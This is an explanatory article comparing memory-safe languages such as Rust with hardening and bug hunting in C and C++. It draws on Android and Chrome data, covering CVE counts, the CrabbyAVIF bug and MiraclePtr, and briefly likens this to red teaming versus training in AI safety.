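# Memory-safe languages versus bug hunting as ways to reduce vulnerabilities, and the comparison with AI training

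## Memory-safety bugs and three ways of dealing with them

A memory-safety bug is a programming error that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Such bugs arise mainly in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer and are the languages of most operating systems, browsers and network software. Attackers have used these bugs for decades to break into computers and phones. Software makers can write code in a language that does not permit the bugs, harden their code so that the bugs do little harm, or find and fix the bugs one at a time. Most large makers do all three but disagree about where to put additional effort. AI safety has a similar dispute. Developers can search a finished model's behaviour for failures, which they call red teaming, or change how they train the model. Some writers argue that red teaming is like bug hunting, and that changing the training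 is like using a safe language.

### A buffer overflow and a use-after-free

A running program keeps its data in memory, which works like a long row of numbered cells. A C programmer who reserves a stretch of cells (a buffer) must keep track of its size. The lines below follow an example in MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

```c
int ids[3];      /* room for three numbers: ids[0], ids[1], ids[2] */
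ids[0] = 123;
ids[3] = 456;    /* a fourth place, which does not exist */
```

C does not check the index, so the last line writes 456 to whatever follows the array in memory, perhaps another variable. Reading or writing past the end of a block of memory is called a buffer overflow.

The error becomes dangerous when an outsider controls how much the program writes. Another of MITRE's examples reserves 64 characters for the name of an internet host and then copies in whatever name a lookup returns, so anyone who can supply a longer name can write to the memory beyond the reserved space. Programmers can make the error even when they check lengths. In a third example, the program checks the length of a text before replacing each ampersand with the five-character code that represents it in a web page, but reserves only four characters for each one. A text made up of ampersands can therefore overflow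 the buffer.

The second common error concerns time. MITRE's *CWE-416* has an example much like this one:

```c
char *msg = malloc(100);     /* reserve 100 bytes; msg holds their address */
if (failed) free(msg);       /* after a failure, release them */
/* ... many lines later ... */
if (failed) write_log(msg);  /* read the released bytes */
```

After the release, `msg` still holds the old address. If the allocator, the component that hands out memory, has since assigned the same block to another part of the program, the last line will read that part's data. Using memory after the program has released it is called a use-after-free.

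The mistake is easy to see in a four-line example. In a browser, the code that frees the memory and the code that later uses it may be in different files written by different people, and the order in which they run may depend on the web page. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes such a bug in the Edge browser. The program took the address of a buffer belonging to a JavaScript object, ran more of the page's JavaScript, which could free the buffer, and then used the old address. Microsoft's testing and code analysis had missed the bug. Memory-safety bugs also include reading a variable before it has a value and some errors in which two threads change the same data at once, but what follows is mostly about overflows and use-after-frees.

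### What an attacker gains

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to cause harm, and an exploit is the input or program that uses it. *Software Memory Safety* (2023), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how attackers usually find and exploit a vulnerability. The attacker runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one crashes it, a technique called fuzzing that defenders also use. The attacker then studies the crash to learn what a carefully built input could make the program do instead.

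A stray read can leak secrets, and a stray write can let an attacker take control of the program, because memory also holds the addresses of instructions the program will run next. An attacker who overwrites one of those addresses can redirect the program to instructions they choose. With a use-after-free, the attacker tries to get their own data into the released block, so that the program treats it as a genuine object and follows the addresses inside. If this works, the attacker's code runs with all the program's permissions. Even a bug in a font reader can be enough to allow this. In a September 2024 post on its Android work, Google judged memory-safety vulnerabilities to be more severe than other types, more often reachable remotely, and more likely to be exploited maliciously.

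Browsers constantly run code from strangers, and their designers assume that some memory-safety bugs will always remain. Google launched Chrome with a sandbox. *A new approach to browser security* (2008), from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, described the sandbox as a restricted environment that limits the damage once an attacker is running code. The browser consists of several processes, or separately running programs. One privileged browser process acts for the user. The renderer processes, which interpret web pages, have almost no rights and can obtain files and other resources only through the browser process. Chromium's *Sandbox* says designers should treat everything inside a renderer as malicious code from the start.

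An attack on the whole machine therefore usually takes two steps, taking over a renderer and then escaping from it. Google (2022) said that the first is often easier and the second trickier. But processes use memory, especially on phones, so Chrome cannot give every component a separate process for each site. Chromium's *Memory safety* mentions the network service, a large C++ component that handles complex data from the internet for many sites together, and concludes that the project is reaching the limits of what sandboxing can do.

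### CVE numbers, severity ratings and the 70% figure

Most public figures on vulnerabilities are based on identifiers from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number. The Edge bug above is CVE-2017-8596. The product's maker often assigns the number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), two flaws should get separate numbers if the maker could fix each independently, and a single number if that is uncertain. A flaw in a product that was never publicly available should get none, so CVE statistics normally omit bugs that developers catch before release.

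The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. In its current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that the score does not measure risk. When a vendor publishes no details about a vulnerability, the NVD assumes the worst and gives it a 10.

Chrome has its own severity scale, which takes the sandbox into account. Under Chromium's severity guidelines, a critical bug lets an attacker read or write anything on the machine that the user could. A bug that gives control of only a renderer is typically rated high, and so is a sandbox escape that first requires a compromised renderer. The guidelines also lower the rating by one level for any use-after-free covered by MiraclePtr, a Chrome protection that should make such bugs impossible to exploit. The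 number of high-severity bugs can therefore fall while the total number of bugs stays the same.

The best-known statistic in the field comes from these records. In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed and gave a CVE number were memory-safety issues, and that the proportion had hardly changed in over a decade. The NSA gives the period as 2006 to 2018. Chromium also found a share of around 70% among 912 bugs of high or critical severity that had affected the stable version of Chrome since 2015, and half of the memory-safety bugs were use-after-frees. Microsoft's figure covers everything with a CVE number, while Chromium's covers only serious bugs. Android's *Memory safety*, a documentation page that links to a 2021 analysis, puts the share at over 60% of high-severity vulnerabilities. The number was persuasive because separate teams with separate code got such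 similar results.

The 70% figure is now out of date for at least some of those who produced it. In Android, memory-safety bugs fell below 20% of vulnerabilities in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The figure also never described software in general, much of which consists of websites and business applications in languages that already prevent these bugs. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the first four are flaws typical of web applications, such as letting an attacker insert a script into a page or a command into a database query. Out-of-bounds writes are fifth and use-after-frees seventh. Both rank higher among weaknesses that attackers are known to have exploited. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), use-after-free is second with 14 vulnerabilities and out-of-bounds write is third with 12.

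### Prevent the bug, make it harmless, or find and fix it

A memory-safe language's compiler or runtime prevents memory-safety bugs by default. The compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and the runtime is support code that works alongside the finished program. In Java or Kotlin, the runtime checks every array index, and a garbage collector releases a block of memory only when the program can no longer reach it. Rust, which is designed for the same jobs as C++, has no garbage collector. Its compiler tracks which part of the program owns each block and rejects code that could use a block after its release. Moving to a memory-safe language is an example of class elimination, which means changing the language, interface or design so that programmers can't write a whole kind of bug by default.

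These languages are memory-safe only by default, and programmers can bypass the protection. In marked sections of unsafe Rust, the programmer, not the compiler, must guarantee some of the safety rules, and a safe program can also call libraries in C. NSA grants that this weakens the protection but notes that it shows reviewers where to look. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NSA still rate these languages the most comprehensive answer to this class of bug, in CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025). Switching requires retraining, slows work while programmers learn, and in some languages makes programs slower. A company's existing C++ code also doesn't benefit unless someone rewrites it.

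Hardening starts from that existing code. A mitigation, such as the sandbox, leaves the bug in place but makes it harder or impossible to exploit. Address randomisation loads the parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker does not know where to redirect execution. Data execution prevention stops the processor from running bytes stored as data. A hardened allocator manages memory so that many memory-safety bugs crash the program or have no effect. C++ libraries can check array bounds while the program runs, so an overflow stops the program in a controlled way.

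A crash is much better for the user than a break-in, though an attacker who only wants to stop the service still succeeds. Many mitigations also give only partial protection. MITRE notes that exploits frequently use one bug to reveal memory addresses, which defeats address randomisation, and then another to take control. According to CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* on buffer overflows, memory-safe languages can prevent every type of memory-safety vulnerability, while other measures may address only certain types.

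Bug hunting means finding and fixing existing bugs. The bugs are found through fuzzing, manual review, outside reports or AI agents, which began working at a new scale in 2026. Static analysis examines source code without running it, so it can cover all of the code, but NSA warns that even the best tools catch only a portion of memory errors and raise many false alarms. Fuzzing raises few false alarms but tests only the code that its inputs reach. Developers often combine it with sanitizers, which are extra checks in a test version of the program that report bad memory accesses as they happen. Bug hunting needs no new language or redesign, and some of its methods find logic errors that no memory-safe language would prevent. But finding no more bugs does not prove that none are left. Google points to vulnerabilities found in code that had already been fuzzed extensively.

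Microsoft used the steady 70% share of memory-safety bugs among its vulnerabilities as evidence against relying on review, training and analysis tools. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the share would stay at 70% however many bugs those efforts removed, as long as they removed memory-safety bugs and other bugs at the same rate.

Google's 2024 post presents the same responses as a history of "generations". The first was reactive patching, which left makers dealing with one incident after another. Next came mitigations, which repeatedly slowed software and took up developers' time. The third was proactive discovery through fuzzing and sanitizers, which in Google's view treats symptoms and needs constant pressure on teams to act on the findings. Google calls the fourth Safe Coding, which means building safety rules into languages, analysis tools and interfaces so that a maker can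 state what its code cannot do instead of listing the precautions it took. This is Google's own account, and the company was arguing for the fourth generation. The post also commits Google to continuing with all four approaches, although the word "generations" suggests that each replaces the last. Chromium's page likewise places checked C++ libraries, hardware protection and safer languages on a spectrum of things to try.

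### Counts, shares and densities

Arguments about which approach works turn on three measures that are easy to confuse. The vulnerability count is the number reported in a period. The share is the fraction that belongs to one class, here memory safety. The density is the number per million lines of code. Take an invented project that consists entirely of C++ in its first year and gains four million lines of Java in its second:

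| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10 million | 14 million |
| Vulnerabilities reported, all classes | 100 | 140 |
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities reported | 70 | 70 |
| Memory-safety share | 70% | 50% |
| Memory-safety density, per million lines | 7 | 5 |

The share has dropped by 20 percentage points and the density by more than a quarter, but users face as many newly reported memory-safety vulnerabilities as before. The density of the C++ code alone is still 7. The Java code has kept their number from growing with the codebase, which is a real gain, but a smaller one than the falling share might suggest.

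All three measures depend on what people found and reported. Nobody directly observes the two underlying quantities: the introduction rate (how many vulnerabilities enter released code per year) and the stock (how many are in it at a given moment). Vulnerability lifetime, the time between a vulnerability's introduction and its fix, links the two. If 70 vulnerabilities enter every year and each stays for three years on average, the stock settles at about 210. Using a memory-safe language for new code lowers the 70, and bug hunting shortens the three years. A mitigation changes neither number, but it can reduce how many of the 210 are worth exploiting.

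## The case for writing new code in memory-safe languages

In a 2024 post, Google's Android security team argued that software makers should write new code in memory-safe languages and leave most of their existing C and C++ in place. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, the team reasoned, and old code becomes safer as people find and fix its bugs. A maker that stopped adding C++ would therefore stop adding new memory-safety bugs, while the old ones gradually disappeared. The team simulated a growing codebase whose developers switched to memory-safe languages over ten years. By the end, memory-safety vulnerabilities had dropped significantly, even though the codebase contained more memory-unsafe code than at the start.

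Writing new code in memory-safe languages costs much less than rewriting an operating system, which Google considers unnecessary. Google recommends spending the money instead on making new Rust code work safely and conveniently with existing C++ and Kotlin. It gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for this in 2024 and has worked on tools, such as Crubit, that help Rust and C++ code call each other. As a precedent, Google says that building safety rules into its development tools worked very well against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a script into a web page.

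Google does replace some old code, mainly parsers, which interpret files and messages that may come from an attacker. Google says parsing errors have historically been among the most common sources of high-severity vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe languages. Chromium's developers have replaced the parsers for PNG images, web fonts and the JSON data format with Rust versions. In April 2026 Google announced a Rust parser for internet address lookups in the Pixel 10's modem, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*.

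### How Rust prevents an overflow and a use-after-free

Here is the array example from earlier, in Rust:

```rust
let mut ids = [0; 3];    // room for three numbers, all 0 at first
ids[0] = 123;
ids[3] = 456;            // the compiler rejects this line
```

The compiler rejects this program because the array has three elements and the last line tries to access a fourth. Usually, though, the index depends on something that isn't available at compile time, such as a number in a file. In that case the compiler adds a bounds check, which compares the index with the array's length each time the program runs that line. If the index is too large, the program stops before it accesses the memory, which Rust programmers call a panic. The compiler can leave out the check where it can prove that the index will always fit, which reduces the slowdown.

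Rust's standard text type also prevents the overflow caused by the ampersand mistake, in which a programmer reserves four characters for each replacement but writes five. The type tracks its available space and moves the text to a larger block when that space runs out, so the same mistake would only make a Rust program slightly slower.

Rust prevents use-after-frees through a system of ownership:

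```rust
let msg = String::from("disk full");
if failed { drop(msg); }         // hand over the text; its memory is released
// ... many lines later ...
if failed { write_log(&msg); }   // the compiler rejects this line
```

Every value has one owner, which here is the variable `msg`. Rust frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope, so the programmer normally doesn't have to free it by hand. Passing the value to a function such as `drop` transfers ownership, so `msg` can't be used afterwards. The compiler checks the possible paths through the code, finds one on which ownership of the text has already moved out of `msg`, and rejects the later use.

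The compiler does not analyze how the two conditions relate, so it would also reject the program if the last line ran only when `failed` was false, which would be harmless. Rust therefore rejects some correct programs, and part of the effort of switching is learning to write code the compiler accepts.

Code often needs to use a value without taking ownership of it. The `&` sign creates a reference, which borrows the value. While a reference is in use, the owner can't release or move the value. A program can have many references that only read a value or a single reference that can change it, but not both at once. The Edge bug described earlier broke this kind of rule, because the browser kept an address while running a script that could free the memory there. A simplified Rust version would look like this:

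```rust
let first = &buffer[0];      // borrow the first item
run_script(&mut buffer);     // rejected: this could change or release the buffer
show(first);                 // the borrowed item is still needed here
```

The programmer has to copy the item before running the script or look it up again afterwards. In a real browser, the JavaScript engine may manage the buffer where the Rust compiler can't check it. Programmers would still have to handle this correctly in the code connecting the engine to the Rust code, with only partial help from the compiler.

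Some data does not fit the one-owner rule, such as a web page whose elements refer to one another. Rust can then track ownership and borrowing partly at run time. A reference counter tracks how many owners a value has and frees the value when the last one is gone. Another standard tool checks borrowing and triggers a panic if two parts of the program try to change a value at the same time.

| Mistake in safe Rust | When Rust catches it | What happens |
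|---|---|---|
| Fixed index past the end of an array | Compile time | The program does not build |
| Index from outside data that is too large | Run time | The program panics |
| Using a value after its release | Compile time | The program does not build |
| Reading a variable before it has a value | Compile time | The program does not build |
| Two threads changing the same data without coordination | Compile time | The program does not build |

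Logic errors and deliberately triggered crashes remain possible.

### What unsafe Rust switches off

An operating system has to control hardware and call existing C libraries, and the compiler can't verify that such code is safe. Rust programmers write it in blocks marked `unsafe`, which allow a few extra operations. The most important are following a raw pointer, which is a memory address without the usual guarantees, and calling functions that the compiler can't check, including C functions.

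Inside an `unsafe` block, the compiler still tracks ownership and borrowing, and `ids[i]` still gets a bounds check unless the programmer calls an unchecked version. Vander Stoep calls it a common misconception that the keyword disables most of Rust's checks.

An unsafe block can still depend on code elsewhere. For example, it can overflow a buffer if it uses a length that safe code calculated wrongly. Programmers therefore try to keep each block small and wrap it in a function that other code can't misuse. Reviewers can then check the block and its wrapper without reading the whole program.

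About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that the software for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, had only two uses of `unsafe`, both to handle a Rust object stored inside a Java object. Because developers gave these uses extra attention, they found and guarded against a possible race condition, an error in which the outcome depends on timing. Google also noted that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Java code are exceptionally rare, even though every Java process relies on some C or C++ code.

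### Android's results from 2019 to 2025

The Android team began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new development around 2019. Memory-safety vulnerabilities have since fallen both in number and as a share of the total:

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | Slightly more than in 2022 | Lower than in 2022 |
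| 2024 | 27 by the September bulletin, or 36 extrapolated to the full year | 24% |
| 2025 | Vander Stoep gives only the share | Under 20% |

The count fell by 84% in five years, based on an extrapolated figure for 2024. Google attributed the small rise in 2023 to an unusually high number of vulnerability reports that year.

The counts come from Android's monthly security bulletins. Google described them as covering critical and high-severity vulnerabilities that its own staff found or outsiders reported through its reward programme. The 2025 data cover code in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust, including Google's own code and the third-party open-source code that Android uses. Vander Stoep published the 2025 share in November but expected it to change little, because makers usually have 90 days to patch a vulnerability and most of the year's reports had already arrived.

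At first, the total number of vulnerabilities held steady at around 20 a month, from 2019 to 2022, so other kinds must have increased while memory-safety bugs declined. Google argued that these other vulnerabilities were less dangerous. Memory-safety bugs made up 36% of the 2022 total but 86% of the critical vulnerabilities and 89% of those exploitable remotely. Over the preceding few years, they accounted for 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers were confirmed to have used. A flaw in a permission check, by contrast, usually exposes one kind of data, and the attacker generally needs to be running code on the phone already.

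Google wrote in 2022 that correlation does not necessarily mean causation, and it listed other changes from the same period, including a hardened allocator called Scudo, new tools for detecting memory errors and more fuzzing. It argued that these changes could not explain the whole shift, because other projects had adopted similar tools without a major change in the mix of their vulnerabilities. Extra fuzzing also finds bugs in old code, which adds to the count.

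Rust can explain only part of the early decline. Android began supporting it with Android 12, in 2021, and in Android 13 it made up about 21% of new code in C, C++ and Rust. Google's broader claim is about all memory-safe languages, including Java and Kotlin. Together, these languages made up a majority of new code for the first time in Android 13. Rust became a large part of systems programming later, and its net growth in Google's own Android code roughly matched that of C++ in 2024 and slightly exceeded it in the first three quarters of 2025.

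The series appears not to have been updated since November 2025, before the AI-driven bug hunts of 2026. Google's November 2026 bulletin lists fixes for 216 flaws, 23 of them critical, according to The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026). That is about ten times the monthly rate of 2022, although the two figures may not cover the same components. The new total is not broken down by type, so it's unclear whether memory-safety bugs are still below 20%.

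### The CrabbyAVIF near miss

As of 2022, Google had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code, but it expected that to change. The first serious case came in 2025, in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that reads AVIF images. The library relies on a separate decoder for the compressed picture data, and one decoder it supports, dav1d, is written mostly in C and assembly language. Exchanging data with such code requires some unsafe Rust.

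The bug was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48530* (2025) attributes it to an incorrect bounds check in several places. Combined with other bugs, it might have let an attacker run code on the phone without any action by the user. SecurityWeek reported that Google's August 2025 bulletin rated it critical. CISA's assessment in the MITRE record gave it a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and listed no known exploitation.

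Scudo, Android's default allocator, had placed inaccessible memory around the block, so the overflow crashed the program before it could overwrite anything useful. Vander Stoep concluded that this made the bug impossible to exploit on devices that use Scudo. Phone makers don't have to use it, but Google is trying to make it mandatory. The crashes also helped developers notice the problem, but the crash reports did not clearly identify an overflow, which slowed the response. Google has since corrected the reports and started work on a training module about unsafe Rust.

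According to Vander Stoep, the bug never reached a public release. CVE rules normally exclude such bugs, but Google assigned this one a number so that the fix would get high priority and staff could track it. The public records leave some doubt about whether the bug was released, because MITRE lists Android 16, which came out in June 2025, as affected. But OSV's *ASB-A-419563680* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the affected version as "16-next", which may refer to a build still in development.

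The timing is consistent with Google's account. Google reserved the CVE number on 22 May, before Android 16 came out in June. Google's code change *crabbyavif fixes for NV12 crashes* also put the fix into the version for the second quarter of 2025. (NV12 is a way of arranging an image's pixels in memory.) If developers made that change before the release, the bug was in Android 16's code but not in the copy that users received.

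### One vulnerability in five million lines

Vander Stoep used the near miss to estimate how common memory-safety vulnerabilities are in Android's Rust code. Android had roughly 5 million lines of Rust and one known potential vulnerability:

- Rust: 1 ÷ 5 million lines = 0.2 per million lines
- C and C++: about 1,000 per million lines, or one in every thousand
- Ratio: 1,000 ÷ 0.2 = 5,000

Vander Stoep describes the result as a reduction of more than 1,000 times. One event is very little data, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact number. If the same code contained five more such bugs, the density would be 1.2 per million, still more than 800 times lower than in C and C++.

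The same figures suggest that unsafe Rust is less dangerous than C, contrary to a common worry. Four percent of the 5 million lines of Rust, or 200,000 lines, is unsafe code. At the C and C++ rate, those lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep is not sure why unsafe Rust does so well but suggests several likely reasons: most compiler checks still apply, unsafe blocks get extra review, and wrapping these blocks in safe functions lets programmers reason about their safety rules locally.

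The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In 2022 Google reported more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in many of Android's C and C++ components, such as those for media, Bluetooth, and contactless payments and data exchange. Researchers have had many years to find bugs in this code, while much of the Rust code is new, so the true ratio may be well below 5,000. But the Rust code would need to contain hundreds of undiscovered vulnerabilities for the ratio to be near 10.

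### Fewer rollbacks and faster reviews

Security measures usually cost time or performance, so a maker might accept the safety argument and still hesitate to switch. Vander Stoep's 2025 data suggest that Rust also makes development smoother at Google:

- Developers rolled back, or withdrew, medium and large Rust changes about four times less often than C++ changes.
- Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review.
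- Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of a similar size.

The difference in rollbacks matters most because a faulty change can force other teams to rebuild their software, investigate what went wrong and add procedures to prevent a repeat.

Google took several steps to make the comparison fair. It grouped changes by size, using the categories in its code review system. It included only changes to Google's own code by Android platform developers, many of whom write both Rust and C++. It also followed the results from 2023 to 2025 to see whether Rust's early advantage would fade as more people used it, and Rust's rollback rate kept falling. Rust needs slightly fewer lines than C++ to do the same thing, so comparing changes of equal size slightly favours C++.

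These steps account fairly well for differences between programmers, but less well for differences between tasks. Google did not assign languages at random, and if developers tend to choose Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for changes to complicated old ones, the Rust changes would be easier to review and less likely to break something even if they were written in C++. The data are good evidence that adopting Rust did not slow Android development, but weaker evidence that the language caused the whole improvement.

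Safer code can also save memory. Android's developers would normally have put a component like the ultra-wideband software in its own process to contain any attack. Because this software was written in Rust, they could run it inside an existing process, which saved several megabytes.

### Memory-safety bugs in Rust code

Critics point out that Rust code can have memory-safety bugs too. Another example followed CrabbyAVIF in December 2025, when the Linux kernel received its first CVE for Rust code, CVE-2025-68260, as Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Rust Code Sees Its First CVE Vulnerability* reported. The bug affected released kernels from Linux 6.18 onwards and was in a Rust rewrite of Binder, the part of Android's kernel that passes messages between processes. A race condition in unsafe code could corrupt the addresses linking items in a list and crash the system. Adding this bug to Vander Stoep's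 count would double the estimated density to 0.4 per million lines, still 2,500 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

A case from Chrome may be more serious. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the September release notes for Chrome 153, lists CVE-2026-87528 as "Type confusion in Rust". In a type confusion, a program treats memory that holds one kind of data as if it held another, such as by using an ordinary number as an address. An outside researcher reported the bug in July, and Google rated it medium.

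The bug affected Chrome on Windows, according to *CVE-2026-87528*, the security company Averlon's copy of the public description. A malicious web page could potentially have used the bug to run code outside the sandbox. The entry gives it a severity score of 9.6 out of 10, far above Chrome's own rating.

Google has not explained the difference or published the cause, and it often restricts bug details until most users have the fix. The compiler should prevent type confusion in safe Rust, so the most likely explanations are a mistake in unsafe Rust, an error in the interface between Rust and C++, or a flaw in the compiler. A compiler flaw would be the most troubling for Rust's supporters, because reviewers who focus on unsafe blocks would not catch it.

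According to the same release notes, Chrome 153 contained 230 security fixes, and all five that Google rated critical were for memory-safety bugs: three use-after-frees, a buffer overflow and an out-of-bounds write. Four were in Chrome's code for 3D graphics and one was in Cast, which sends media to other devices. Chrome has much more C++ than Rust, so these numbers aren't a direct comparison of the two languages, but they do show that familiar C++ bugs still cause many of the browser's worst problems.

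Vander Stoep replies that Rust does not have to be perfect. Attackers often need several vulnerabilities to get past a system's defences, so making vulnerabilities much rarer strengthens every other protection. This is a reasonable answer for anyone choosing a language for new code, but the other protections still matter. The CrabbyAVIF bug did no harm because Android also had a hardened allocator.

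### Support from governments

The most prominent endorsement of memory-safe languages has come from the United States government. In June 2025, NSA (2025) and CISA published joint guidance urging developers to adopt them. *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities*, a summary from the security research network SoS-VO, lists Go, Java, C#, Swift, Python and Ruby alongside Rust as languages the guidance names. Many of these are unsuitable for an operating system's lowest layers but work well for applications and servers.

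The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had joined an earlier appeal on memory safety, which NSA lists as a December 2023 release.

The 2025 guidance accepts some continued use of C and C++. According to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*, the agencies recognise that languages without memory safety sometimes remain "practical necessities", particularly in legacy systems, existing codebases and third-party libraries.

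## The case for hardening the C and C++ code that exists

Google (2025) estimated that it had around a billion lines of C++. A company with that much C++ would depend on it for many years even if it wrote all new code in Rust. According to Android's *Memory safety*, rewriting all of the platform's memory-unsafe code in Rust isn't feasible. Chrome's security team wrote in *Stronger with every update* (Google, July 2026) that the vast majority of the Chromium codebase was still C++. Supporters of hardening conclude that companies have to make the bugs in this code harmless without rewriting it.

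Hardening also works on bugs that nobody has found, because a mitigation can block every bug of the kind it targets, while a fix removes only one known bug. In the design draft *MiracleObject*, the Chrome engineer haraken (2023) warned that the use-after-frees Chrome's tools and outside researchers detect are a very small subset of those in the code, and questioned whether fixing every detectable one would be worth the engineering effort. AI agents have since reduced the effort needed for triage and fixing.

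### How MiraclePtr handles a use-after-free

When Google introduced MiraclePtr in 2022 to protect Chrome against use-after-frees, it explained that these bugs usually occur because one programmer makes a reasonable assumption about how long some data will exist, and a later change elsewhere makes the assumption false. More careful programming therefore does little to prevent them.

MiraclePtr replaces ordinary C++ pointers, which are bare memory addresses, with a type named `raw_ptr` that keeps track of its own existence. This example is similar to Google's:

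```cpp
struct Menu {
  raw_ptr<Tab> tab_;               // formerly Tab* tab_
  void Reload() { tab_->Reload(); }
};

Tab* tab = new Tab();              // 1. reserve a block for the tab
Menu menu{tab};                    // 2. the menu stores the tab's address
delete tab;                        // 3. the user closes the tab
menu.Reload();                     // 4. use-after-free
```

1. Chrome's memory allocator, PartitionAlloc, reserves a block for the tab, with a little extra space for a hidden reference count. The count records how many MiraclePtrs hold the block's address.
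2. The menu stores the address in a MiraclePtr, which raises the count to 1.
3. The program releases the tab. Because the count is above 0, PartitionAlloc puts the block in quarantine instead of making it available for reuse, and overwrites its contents with the repeated byte 0xEF.
4. The menu follows the old address and finds only 0xEF bytes. If the program treats some of them as another address, which it often must do to call one of the object's functions, it crashes, because no valid memory is there.

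When the menu disappears or switches to another tab, the count returns to 0 and PartitionAlloc can reuse the block.

The Rust compiler would reject the equivalent program. MiraclePtr allows the mistake but stops the attacker from choosing what the program finds at the old address. Chromium's developer guide, *raw_ptr&lt;T&gt; (aka. MiraclePtr, aka. BackupRefPtr, aka. BRP)*, notes that reading the released block does not itself cause a crash, so a program that reads 0xEF as an ordinary number could continue with a wrong value.

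Google compared about ten designs before choosing this one, then rewrote more than 15,000 pointers. It first enabled the protection in the browser process on Windows and Android. That process is one of the few places where an attacker who controls a renderer can try to escape the sandbox. Removing exploitable bugs there makes the whole attack harder, even if the renderer is no more secure than before.

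### The January 2024 evaluation

Google counted 168 reports of use-after-free bugs from MiraclePtr's launch in 2022 to January 2024, on platforms where it was active and excluding bugs inside the sandboxed renderer. MiraclePtr had made 57% of these bugs, or about 96, unexploitable, compared with Google's forecast of 50%.

Google had to keep extending MiraclePtr to reach that figure. One extension added support for pointers stored as arguments for a function to use later, which covered 39 more bugs. If all 39 were among the 168, the original version would have covered only about a third of them.

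The 57% is the share of known use-after-frees in Chrome that attackers could no longer exploit. The number of bugs was unchanged at 168, and each still needed a fix to stop Chrome from crashing or misbehaving. The result is also weak evidence about unreported bugs, which may occur in different kinds of code.

MiraclePtr also helps Google find bugs. The 0xEF pattern causes crashes within a small, predictable range of addresses, so Google can pick them out of the crash reports from users' devices. In 2023, Google identified six critical vulnerabilities in the default setup of Chrome's stable version, five of them through MiraclePtr crash reports. Fixing the bugs found this way still matters. Google fixed an earlier one, CVE-2022-3038, in Chrome 105, but months later its threat analysts found attackers exploiting it against users of another Chromium-based browser that had not yet shipped the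 fix.

The main drawback was higher memory use. The browser process used 5.5–8% more memory on desktop computers and about 2% more on Android. Across all of Chrome's processes, the increase was 1–3%. The hidden count takes only four bytes, but PartitionAlloc allocates blocks in fixed sizes, so a request for exactly 4,096 bytes now needs a 5,120-byte block. Page loading did not slow measurably. Opening a tab on Android took 1.5% longer, and some other delays increased slightly. Google judged that users would not notice.

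### The pointers that MiraclePtr misses

MiraclePtr protects pointers stored as fields of larger objects, such as `tab_` above. It does not protect ordinary local variables, which a function creates and discards each time it runs, because updating the count every time would slow the browser. A survey that haraken cited in 2023 found that MiraclePtr covered 55% of use-after-frees in the processes where it was active. The remaining 45% broke down like this:

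| Where the unprotected pointer was | Share of the uncovered bugs |
|---|---|
| Local variables, including a function's pointer to its own object | 42% |
| Third-party code | 25% |
| Lists and other containers of pointers | 14% |
| Elsewhere | 18% |

Chromium's guide still lists the protection as on by default only outside the renderer, although Chrome Security was ready to begin rolling it out in renderers in mid-2024 and was studying the effect on speed. The protection isn't on by default in Chrome for iOS either.

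MiracleObject is meant for the local variables. It protects chosen types of object instead of individual pointers, so the program doesn't have to count anything. In haraken's design, when a thread (one of the instruction sequences a process runs in parallel) releases a marked object, the allocator overwrites it and holds its memory block until the thread has finished its current round of work. By then, the functions that were running have ended, so their local variables no longer exist.

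An attacker could try to defeat this by making the program release enough objects to fill the quarantine. The draft therefore sets a limit, for example 10 MB. If the quarantine exceeds it, the allocator searches the thread's local variables for anything that looks like the address of a quarantined block and keeps those blocks in quarantine. The search can miss a pointer, so haraken aimed to make exploitation harder and expressly did not promise enough protection to justify a lower severity rating.

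Google is now deploying MiracleObject and aims to neutralise up to 90% of use-after-frees on the main thread of the GPU process, which handles graphics. Google accepts slower code there in exchange, whereas it mostly avoided slowdowns with MiraclePtr.

### Allocators that keep memory apart

PartitionAlloc makes exploitation harder even without MiraclePtr. According to Chromium's *PartitionAlloc Design*, the allocator divides a process's memory into partitions, each with its own range of addresses that it never reuses for another partition. It also reserves each page of memory within a partition for blocks of one size. If a browser keeps text from web pages in one partition and its own objects in another, an attacker who triggers a use-after-free on an object can't replace it with text they wrote.

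Objects of the same size in the same partition can still replace one another, and very large blocks do not get this separation. Google is therefore also separating types of data that contain addresses from types that do not. An attacker can often choose the exact bytes of a picture or a piece of text, and the new division should make the program less likely to treat those bytes as addresses.

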